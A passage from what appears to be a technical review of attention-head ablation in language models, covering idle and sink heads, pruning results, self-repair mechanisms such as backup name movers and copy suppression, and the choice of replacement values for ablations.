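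The large gap between the last two columns matters more for ablation. For syntax, around 70 per cent of heads are facilitating in at least one run, but only about 1 per cent are facilitating in every run. In the paper's interpretation, the model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and different runs settle on different sets. Some of the variation could also come from the fitting procedure.

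The toy model from the first section, which outputs the larger of two equal signals, shows how this could happen. A fit under pressure to close heads will close head A or head B, but not both. The head left open then scores as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, and another seed may reverse the result. Yet in the intact model, removing either one changes nothing. The 26 per cent of heads that are facilitating for syntax were needed after the fit had closed many others, so that figure is not an estimate of how many heads would have an effect if removed alone.

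### Heads with nothing to read

A head may also be dispensable because it does nothing on the inputs tested. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so they can't all be zero. But the head's output can still be close to zero if most of the weight is on a position whose value vector, W_V x_j, is close to zero. That position is often the first token. Researchers call a token that draws a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning an *attention sink*.

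Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 10. A head that puts 99 per cent of its weight on the first token produces a weighted average of length at most 0.2, so ablating it removes almost nothing. A head that puts all its weight on one of the other tokens produces a vector of length 10.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways of scoring how inactive a head is. Six of them measure the attention weights, the value vectors or the head's output, and the other six divide each of these by the average for the layer. The score that worked best for most models was the relative size of the output:

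$$s_i = \frac{\text{average length of head } i\text{'s output vectors}}{\text{mean of that average over all heads in the layer}}$$

For each input, they zeroed all the heads whose scores fell below a threshold together. They looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. When they selected heads by average attention to the first token, that share averaged 4.61 per cent. With the best of the other 11 scores for each model, it averaged 12.18 per cent and ranged from 5.76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.60 per cent in a version of OLMo-2-7B. Attention to the first token doesn't reliably identify idle heads, because a head can attend mostly to that token and still write something, or attend elsewhere and write almost nothing.

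The heads that make up the 12 per cent change with every input, so an engineer could not use the figure as a list of heads to delete. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, labelling 15 per cent of heads inactive on MMLU takes a threshold of 0.457, so some "inactive" heads have outputs nearly half as large as the average in their layer. The 12 per cent therefore includes both idle heads and heads with small outputs that the answers don't depend on. It also comes from multiple-choice questions, which the model answers in a single pass. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that when a model generates longer text, wrongly zeroing one head could spoil everything after it.

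The removable share was higher on two other multiple-choice tests. It was 14.45 per cent on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, and 21.38 per cent on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge.

A head that is idle on one kind of text may be active on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2024), who zeroed three heads of Llama-2-7B one at a time and found that the effect on the loss depended on whether the input was Wikipedia text or code from GitHub. A head that was dormant on Wikipedia could be removed there without changing the loss. Testing such a head only on encyclopedia articles would give a null result and show nothing about what the head does with code. Measuring the size of the head's output on the test prompts, which takes one run of the intact model, shows whether the head was idle on them.

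### Pruning sink heads, or repairing them

In January 2026, Sok and colleagues proposed using attention sinks to decide which heads to prune. They score each head by the average attention weight it puts on the beginning-of-text token. In their single-head ablations, removing a high-scoring head left MMLU accuracy close to the baseline. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, most clearly in Gemma-3-4B. They suggest that this model is more sensitive because it has only 272 heads, while the other two have more than a thousand each. However, they compared only three models, which differ in many other ways.

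They then removed the highest-scoring heads together without retraining, leaving the first and last layers intact. At a pruning ratio of 12.5 per cent, the average score on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell by less than a point in Gemma-3-4B (64.8 to 64.1) and Qwen3-4B (64.9 to 64.3).

Pruning lowered performance much more when the model had to write out an answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, pruning at the same ratio lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 86.1 to 31.7 per cent and Gemma-3-4B's from 39.2 to 26.3 per cent, but Gemma-3-12B's by only about 5 points. Gemma-3-4B's score for summarising long government reports roughly halved. At a pruning ratio of 25 per cent, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55, and its MMLU accuracy fell by 13 points.

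"Garbage attention" is a poor name for heads whose removal cuts a model's arithmetic score by more than half. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their behaviour on MMLU questions, and some of these heads may attend to other tokens during a calculation. Alternatively, each removal may cause a small error, and these errors may accumulate over a long answer. In either case, a null result on a multiple-choice exam does not show that the heads are idle in general.

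*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, March 2026) studies four BLOOM models, in which 31 to 44 per cent of heads put most of their attention on the first token. BLOOM encodes position with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, at a different rate for each head. Schallon argues that the heads with the steepest penalties collapse onto the first token because of a defect in ALiBi, and that such heads are not redundant.

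The paper's own numbers contradict this explanation. For head *h* out of *H*, counting from zero, the penalty per token of distance is

$$m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

which shrinks as *h* rises. In a layer with 16 heads, the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens is 70.7 for head 0 and 0.39 for head 15. The collapsed heads are mostly numbers 9 to 15, which have the weakest penalties. A steep penalty would stop a head from attending to the start of a long text, so ALiBi may influence which heads can use the first token as a sink, but the schedule doesn't show that it forces them to. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models have sink heads too, without using ALiBi.

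The result of the repair experiment doesn't depend on that explanation. In the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, Schallon gave the collapsed heads new random query, key and value matrices and set their output matrices to zero, so the heads initially output zero. Schallon then trained only these heads, and the number of "healthy" heads rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training the collapsed heads without first resetting them revived none of them.

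A head counts as "healthy" if it puts no more than half of its attention on the first token and doesn't put nearly all of it on any one position. The count therefore measures where heads attend, not whether the model uses their output. Ablating the repaired heads would have tested this, but Schallon doesn't report doing so. Perplexity improved from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but worsened from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 held-out prompts.

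Schallon attributes the worse result to specialisation in the training text, citing a model repaired with ordinary web text that had lower perplexity than the original on other web text (29.30 against 32.42). But training 17.5 per cent of a model's parameters on web text could have that effect even if no head revived. A fair control would train the same parameters on the same text without resetting them and compare the perplexities.

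The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Sok and colleagues ask whether the trained model can do without this kind of head, while Schallon asks whether further training could make it useful and accepts that removing collapsed heads from the current model does little harm. Only the trained model matters for a localisation experiment, and the evidence supports calling many of its sink heads dispensable for multiple-choice questions. Calling an idle head "redundant" is still misleading, because it suggests that another component does the same work. If the head was writing nothing, a search for its backup will find nothing, because there is no work to take over.

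### Choosing the reference class

A new experiment needs a base rate from a set of comparison heads (its reference class), and that rate can change completely with the model and its stage of training. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each of the 16 heads in a small four-layer transformer at several points in its training on an artificial task. Before the model had learned the task, no removal raised the loss by as much as 0.02. Afterwards, removing any one of the four first-layer heads raised it by more than 3.

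A head's layer also matters in full-sized models. The head whose removal cut MATH500 accuracy to near zero was in the first layer, while the sink heads that Sok and colleagues could remove most safely were concentrated in deep layers. An average over the whole network would understate how often removing a head does harm in the first layer and overstate it in many of the later ones.

A claim about what a head does should be tested on a task as narrow as the claim. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their effect on GSM8K. Performance dropped by about 41 percentage points on GSM8K and 60 on arithmetic, but by only 1 on general tasks, so a general benchmark alone would have shown almost no effect. The way the prompt presents the task can also matter. Nam and colleagues found gates that lowered accuracy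 on forming plurals from 98 per cent to zero when the prompt gave an instruction, but only to 92 per cent when it gave examples.

Including idle heads lowers the share of heads whose removal has an effect. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, of which 19 are idle on the test prompts, and removing any one of 3 others has an effect. The share is 9 per cent of all heads but 23 per cent of the 13 active ones. If the head being tested is active, 23 per cent is the appropriate comparison.

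Researchers need to set the threshold before the sweep, in the same units as the claim. If they publish the effect of every head, not only the best one, later readers can apply their own threshold.

Published rates rarely match on all these points, so the experimenter usually has to measure one. If the experimenter suspects that a head in layer 20 of an 8-billion-parameter model copies names, a reasonable reference class is every other head in layers 18 to 22 that is active on the same prompts. Each is ablated in the same way, and the effect is measured on the same logit. With 32 heads per layer, this takes at most 159 ablations. If 8 of 159 heads reach the threshold, the base rate is about 5 per cent. If none of the 159 does, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate is still about 2 per cent.

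## How the rest of the network makes up for a missing head

Idle heads account for some null results, but removing a head that was clearly helping can also change very little. One reason is self-repair, in which later components make up for part of the loss. The first detailed example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

### Mary, John and the name movers

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most likely mistake is "John". They measured the margin between the two, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

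Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads. Some of these detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John. Finally, three *name-mover heads*, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output (the first number is the layer, and both numbers count from zero). To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

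Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three name movers with averages taken over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5 per cent, or about 0.18, although on this account removing those heads should wreck the behaviour. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the same heads changes the margin by 0.28, or 11 per cent, from an original 2.57. They set the outputs to zero, and their starting margin suggests they used different sentences, so the two percentages needn't agree.

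After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated their search and found other heads that raised the logit of "Mary". They called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes what a head does on this task after the removal, rather than one type of head. Gong and colleagues identify backups as heads whose importance grows after a removal. They found that ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven single ablations.

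### A head that subtracts

Part of the recovery on this task comes from heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of "Mary" in the intact model. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. After the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, because words that have occurred once often recur. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this *copy suppression*.

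They checked both halves of the mechanism in the head's weights. For 96 per cent of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 85 per cent, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. When they deleted everything the head does apart from these two steps, 76.9 per cent of its effect on general web text remained.

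In the Mary sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and pushes the logit down. Once the name movers are gone, the prediction is weaker and the head pushes down less. The logit partly recovers without any other head copying the name. To measure how much of the repair works this way, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution to the margin before the ablation, x_c, with its contribution afterwards, y_c. The share of head *c* is

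$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the components downstream of the name movers. The two suppressing heads account for 39 per cent.

When the name movers predict "Mary", a suppressing head attends to her name more, while a backup head attends to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy her name. It isn't clear which part of the name movers' output the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part that directly encodes a prediction of "Mary" from the signal that reaches the later heads' queries, and most backup heads hardly changed. Something else in the name movers' output must be lowering their attention to her name.

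### Repair outside the Mary task

A result from a single task in a small model may not generalize, so McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated whole attention layers, not single heads, by replacing a layer's output at the last token with its output on another prompt. They repeated each ablation with 15 different replacement prompts and measured the logit of the model's preferred next token.

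In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that late feed-forward layers usually lower the logit of the preferred token, and lower it less after an attention layer that promotes that token is removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The name Hydra fits only the attention response, but the feed-forward response can account for almost all the compensation, as it did when they removed layer 23.

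An attention layer is a much larger thing to remove than a head, and recalling facts is only one of a model's tasks. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on ordinary training text, a million tokens of it for most models, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

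$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The replacement output usually has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is roughly the head's original direct effect with the sign reversed. For the head in the first section's example, the formula gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.7 instead of 0.2, the result would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than repair, because later components do worse without the head's output.

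They found self-repair, usually partial, for many heads in the later layers of every model family they tried. The repaired amount varied so widely from token to token, even for one head, that they could find no rule such as "late heads recover 70 per cent". On some tokens the repair exceeded the original direct effect, so the logit rose when they removed a head that had been raising it. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, which has a sizeable direct effect on many tokens, they saw no clear relation between that effect and the change in the logit after removal. A head's average over prompts can therefore tell an experimenter little about any particular prompt.

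### Later heads and cancelling neurons

Self-repair has at least three sources. The first is later heads that take over, as the backup name movers do. An increase in their contribution doesn't prove that they protect the output, since later components might cancel it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the Mary task and six Pythia models. They ablated the heads that retrieve the name and held some of the responding heads at their pre-ablation output to prevent them from responding. As a control, they did the same to heads that had shown little response. They conclude that the selected responses protect the margin at every model size.

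The second source of self-repair is a later component that stops cancelling an earlier one, which Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. In their example, an early component adds *x* to a logit, and a later one reads that signal and adds −0.7*x*, so the pair contributes 0.3*x*. If an experimenter zeroes the early component, the later one's contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by only 0.3*x*, although the early component's direct effect was *x*, so the remaining 0.7*x* counts as self-repair. Copy suppression is a case of anti-erasure carried out by attention heads.

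McGrath and colleagues had seen erasure in whole feed-forward layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to single neurons within such layers. On the tokens where repair was greatest, the neuron that contributed most usually lowered the right token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases.

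A few neurons can look more important than they are, though. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40 per cent of the neurons in the last layer change a little in response to an ablation, and that most of these small changes cancel out. The largest positive changes alone can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. The compensating neurons also vary with the text, so those found on one prompt may not be the same on the next. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

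### The final rescaling

The third source isn't a head or a neuron. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Calculations of direct effect treat S as fixed, but an ablation changes the stream and with it S. Rushing and Nanda derive the consequence for a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else comes after it:

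$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

S is the scale in the intact run, and S′ is the scale after the ablation. Heads that predict the right token tend to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing one usually shortens the stream. S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains.

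Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets 0.19 of the drop without any component responding to the head's removal.

How much the scale changes can depend on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent of tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Zero ablation shortens the stream most reliably because it removes the head's output and adds nothing back. If the ratio in the example above is 1.06, the first term becomes 0.6, the second becomes −0.53, and the logit rises by 0.07. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises when they zeroed a helpful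 last-layer head in the same model. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, though, all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a removed head's direct effect. They averaged over only the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, counting values below 0 as 0 and values above 100 per cent as 100. For example, if rescaling made up for −200 per cent of the direct effect on one token and 60 per cent on another, the plain average would be −70 per cent, but their method would give 30 per cent. They offer the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a measurement of its size, and later citations should keep these caveats.

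The 30 per cent figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of the self-repair. In the paper's example, the direct effect is 0.5 and the self-repair is 0.3, so 30 per cent of the direct effect would be 0.15, or half of the self-repair.

Two studies from 2026 find a smaller role for rescaling. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits of the margin. Other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51 of this and weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute to rescaling at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. Some of the difference is probably because both studies measure a margin between two answers, and rescaling enlarges a margin only in proportion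 to its size. If the runner-up in the example above has a logit of 8, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the right token's logit but only 0.04 to its lead.

### A switch or a counterweight

An ordinary ablation compares the network with and without a head. In the toy model, B sends 0 while A is working and 1 when A is gone, and two different mechanisms could produce that result. B might switch on when A's signal disappears, or it might always send 1 minus whatever A sends. Setting A to half strength would tell them apart, because B would send 0.5 under the second mechanism.

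Ahmad and colleagues ran a version of this test. They gave four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model they found one or two neurons that carry a little over half of the verdict. They then set these neurons to values along a line between their activations on the two statements. A dose λ of 1 is the intact value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much a later unit contributes to the verdict. A straight line fitted well:

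$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

own_r is the unit's contribution when the early neurons carry no signal, and the slope γ_r measures how strongly its contribution changes with that signal. A unit with a negative γ_r is a *counterweight*. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

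The formula also covers heads that look dormant. If own = 1 and γ = −1, a unit's two terms cancel in the intact model, so it contributes 0 there and 1 at the midpoint. The unit was responding to the earlier signal all along, though an experimenter who only removes things would describe it as a backup switching on.

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues claim that it has one, but their results support a narrower conclusion. They chose the 81 units because these write words for truth and falsehood, tested them on a task with two opposite answers, and averaged over prompts. The response was also linear only within the natural range of activations and levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The token-by-token variation that Rushing and Nanda saw still needs explaining on open text, where no single contrast separates one answer from another.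 But the dose results do show that many apparent replacements are gradual responses already present in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues had also described the effects they measured as roughly linear.

### Why trained networks do this

A trained model never runs with a head missing, so its ability to work without one looks like wasted capacity. Researchers have offered four explanations for why models have this ability.

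Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause. Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was not, and it still repaired itself. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout too. McGrath and colleagues say their result disproves the hypothesis. It shows that dropout isn't necessary for repair, but dropout could still make repair stronger in models trained with it. Training the same model with and without dropout would settle this.

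*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) offers limited evidence that training on a task can increase repair. As the model trained further on the Mary task, self-repair of head 9.9 grew steadily and then changed abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads may be responsible. But the evidence covers only one head and includes no run without dropout, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation that practice at copying names produces more heads that copy names.

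McGrath and colleagues conjectured that self-repair might arise even without dropout, because gradient descent sometimes breaks a component during training and a network that tolerates the loss would do better. Nobody in these studies has observed a component breaking this way. Copy suppression also makes the conjecture less necessary, since head 10.7 improves predictions when nothing is missing, so its role in self-repair doesn't need a separate explanation.

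A third explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the *iterative inference hypothesis*, is that the stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer corrects the errors that remain in it. Several heads can correct the same error, so the first one to do it leaves less for the others to correct. If that head is missing, the error is still there when a later head reads the stream, and the later head can correct it. In support, Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers do move names on general text with nothing ablated. These heads also start doing so on the Mary task if the experimenter gives them the version of the stream that the name movers normally read. In a different test, Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to that head's own input. The head then contributed less, as if the error had already been corrected.

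In the same experiment, some heads contributed more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Rushing and Nanda also list kinds of heads that the network doesn't seem to compensate for, including those that attend to the previous token and those that continue a repeated sequence. Many later heads depend on the output of such heads, so removing one may leave the later heads without the information they need to compensate. The hypothesis would then apply only near the end of the network, where a component's output goes more or less directly into the logits.

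Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers correct each other even in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs is about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact reversal. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent after 5 per cent of training but visible by 21 per cent, so the model learns it. The correction is stronger when the previous layer's output is larger, as anti-erasure requires.

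However, GPT-2 models show no such reversal, and researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2 small, so reversal by the next layer can't be the general cause. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest that GPT-2 and Phi lack this reversal for reasons related to dropout in those architectures. If so, dropout would be associated with less of this kind of correction, while Wang's hypothesis might lead one to expect more.

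Finally, self-repair may be partly a side effect of ablation. Replacing one head's output can create combinations of activations that no text would produce, and that the network was therefore never trained to handle. Rescaling fits this explanation well, especially when the output is replaced with zeros. Rushing and Nanda say they first thought the models were repairing themselves deliberately, but became more cautious after finding that normalisation caused part of the repair.

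The shock of an unnatural input does not seem to be the main cause, because disturbances of the same size don't always bring out the same response. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage, depth and effect on the output, but this did not reveal the backup name movers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance. Compensation also occurs after gentler damage. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, leaving the heads running, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution but the margin fell by only 0.54. In Ahmad's experiment, the doses for which the straight line held were within each neuron's natural range.

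There is fairly good evidence that self-repair is a side effect of computations that are useful in the intact model, such as suppressing overconfident copying. These computations happen to reduce the effect of removing a head when their input disappears. The evidence is against most self-repair being a side effect in the other sense, an artefact of strange inputs, though rescaling is a partial exception. It is still unclear why training favours these computations. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the computations may curb overconfidence or undo naive copying by earlier heads, but say they haven't tested either idea.

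### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, and their results give one reason not to assume that a small model's repair rate holds in a large one. They removed enough retrieval heads from each model to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution, estimating the exact point by interpolation, and measured how much the margin fell.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
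|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restored by the rest of the network | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in the margin | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |

The small model more than made up for the loss, while the large one recovered about a quarter of it. Most of the difference comes from copy suppression. The small model has more of it when intact, so more is released when the head is removed. The other heads' response is also weaker in the largest model, where it made up for about 9 per cent of the loss that remained after that release, compared with about 80 per cent in the smallest.

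Reading off the prediction after each layer suggests why. In the four smaller models, the margin rises above its final value partway through the network, and later layers bring it back down. In the two largest, it is highest at the end. Gupta and colleagues propose that small models overshoot and need the correction. In four of the models, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits the proposal but doesn't establish it.

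The trend also appeared in OPT, another model family, but it still concerns only one task. Model size alone doesn't determine the repair rate, since McGrath and colleagues measured about 70 per cent repair in a 7-billion-parameter model when they removed whole layers and tested it on factual prompts.

### Whether ablation still finds the main heads

Self-repair makes ablation understate what a head contributes. Rushing and Nanda argue that this often does little harm, because someone looking for a circuit only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones. Importance is heavy-tailed, meaning a few heads matter far more than the rest. Suppose two heads have direct effects of 2 and 1.5 logits and a third has 0.02. If the network repairs 70 per cent of the first two effects, ablating those heads still lowers the logit by 0.6 and 0.45, each more than twenty times the effect of the third.

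The argument depends on repair being partial and fairly similar across important heads. At 99 per cent repair, the first head's effect would shrink to 0.02, making it indistinguishable from the third. Rushing and Nanda accept that repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow tasks, and that heads near the threshold may be misclassified.

In the Mary task, ablating all three name movers at once lowered the margin by 5 per cent, so a screen with a 10 per cent threshold would have missed the heads that normally supply the answer. Wang and colleagues found them because they had measured each head's direct effect on the logits, excluding any changes in later heads.

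## Designing the removal: what to replace, where to cut and what to measure

Whether an ablation detects a head's contribution also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the head's output, where in the computation they make the replacement, and which metric they compare afterwards. A poor choice in any of these can hide a useful head's contribution or make an idle head look useful.

### What to put in the head's place

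A head's output on a prompt *x* is the sum of its average over some reference set of prompts and its deviation from that average:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation keeps μ and removes only δ(x), as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out. Suppose a head writes a number between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt. The number carries almost no information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained with a value near 5 there. Zeroing the head could therefore do a lot of damage even when mean ablation does almost none. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because it isn't necessarily a neutral state for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zeros to measure how benchmark scores change when a head's contribution is removed entirely. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the head is necessary under complete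 removal.

The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts go into the average. An average over sentences like the one about Mary and John keeps whatever the head writes on all such sentences, perhaps a signal that a name comes next. An average over web text would mostly lose that signal. Li and Janson compute a separate average for each token position from 20,000 prompts. If only one prompt reaches position 25, the average there is that prompt's own value, and the ablation removes nothing. To avoid this, they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

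Resample ablation gives the later layers a familiar kind of vector, but one that carries information about the wrong prompt. Li and Janson distinguish *deletion*, the loss of information about the current prompt, from *spoofing*, the insertion of false or contradictory information. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that information is deleted, the best prediction is a probability of one half for each label, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the component's output comes from the other input instead, the classifier assigns a probability of one to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. That loss is a very misleading measure of how much the model relied on the component's information.

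A matched counterfactual input reduces this problem by changing only one detail of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while activations from an Italian translation find those that deal with the language. The method is blind to everything the two prompts share. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal a head that signals that the answer is a country. It also needs pairs of prompts that match token by token, and for many behaviours nobody can write them. (Some papers, including *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use "resample ablation" for this matched version.)

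Li and Janson propose a fifth option, *optimal ablation*, which replaces the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \;\mathbb{E}_x\, D\bigl(M(x)\,\|\,M_a(x)\bigr)$$

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M_a(x) is its prediction with the head's output fixed at *a*, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant *a*. Zero and the mean are constants, and the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from different constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

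Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn. The last column gives the average divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Replacement | What the experiment tests | How familiar the result is to later layers | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Whether the model needs anything the head writes | The head may never output zero | 0.0584 |
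| Mean | Whether it needs the part that varies between prompts | Typical in size, but perhaps never a real output | 0.0405 |
| Resample | Whether output from another prompt misleads it | A real output in the wrong context | 0.0559 |
| Matched counterfactual | Whether it needs the head's information about one detail | A real output in nearly the right context | 0.0296 |
| Optimised constant | How well it can do with any fixed output | Chosen to disturb later layers least, but not necessarily natural | 0.0035 |

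For the median component, the optimised constant did only 11 per cent as much damage as zeros, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as the mean. Li and Janson conclude that most of what the older methods measure is spoofing. But they concede that an optimised constant may bring out mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task, so it is safer to treat the result as the least damage possible once the head's information is lost. Finding the constant also takes time. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, stopping early if the loss on separate data stops improving.

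All five options create the unnatural combinations of activations mentioned in the previous section. Li and Janson point out that a network's internal values almost determine one another, so changing any one of them creates such a combination. The options differ in how much these combinations disturb the later layers.

The choice between zeros and means matters less when the effect is large. For the five heads that *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* selected on GSM8K, zeros lowered the score by 41 points and means by 36, a difference well within the variation between samples. Zeroing five random heads lowered the score by about 6 points, with a standard deviation almost as large. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that its selected heads still mattered when zeros replaced means. But when it kept only the selected heads and ablated all the others,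 its results varied more with zeros than with means.

Replacing a head's output with its mean is a reasonable default for a first sweep, and repeating the sweep with zeros shows whether the head's constant part matters. A positive result is most convincing under a gentle replacement, because less of the damage could be due to spoofing. A null result is more convincing under a harsh replacement, although zeros can also hide part of a loss by changing the final rescaling. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using values from matched prompts, where these exist, over zeros or means.

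### Where to cut

Multiplying the heads' stacked results by the layer's output matrix is called the *output projection*. As the first section showed, it amounts to a sum with one term per head:

$$\text{layer output} = W_O \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_H \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

Here z_h is head *h*'s weighted average of value vectors. Setting z_3 to zero removes the third term and nothing else. After the projection, the terms have already been added together, and no group of coordinates belongs to a single head. A layer with two heads, each producing one number, is enough to show this:

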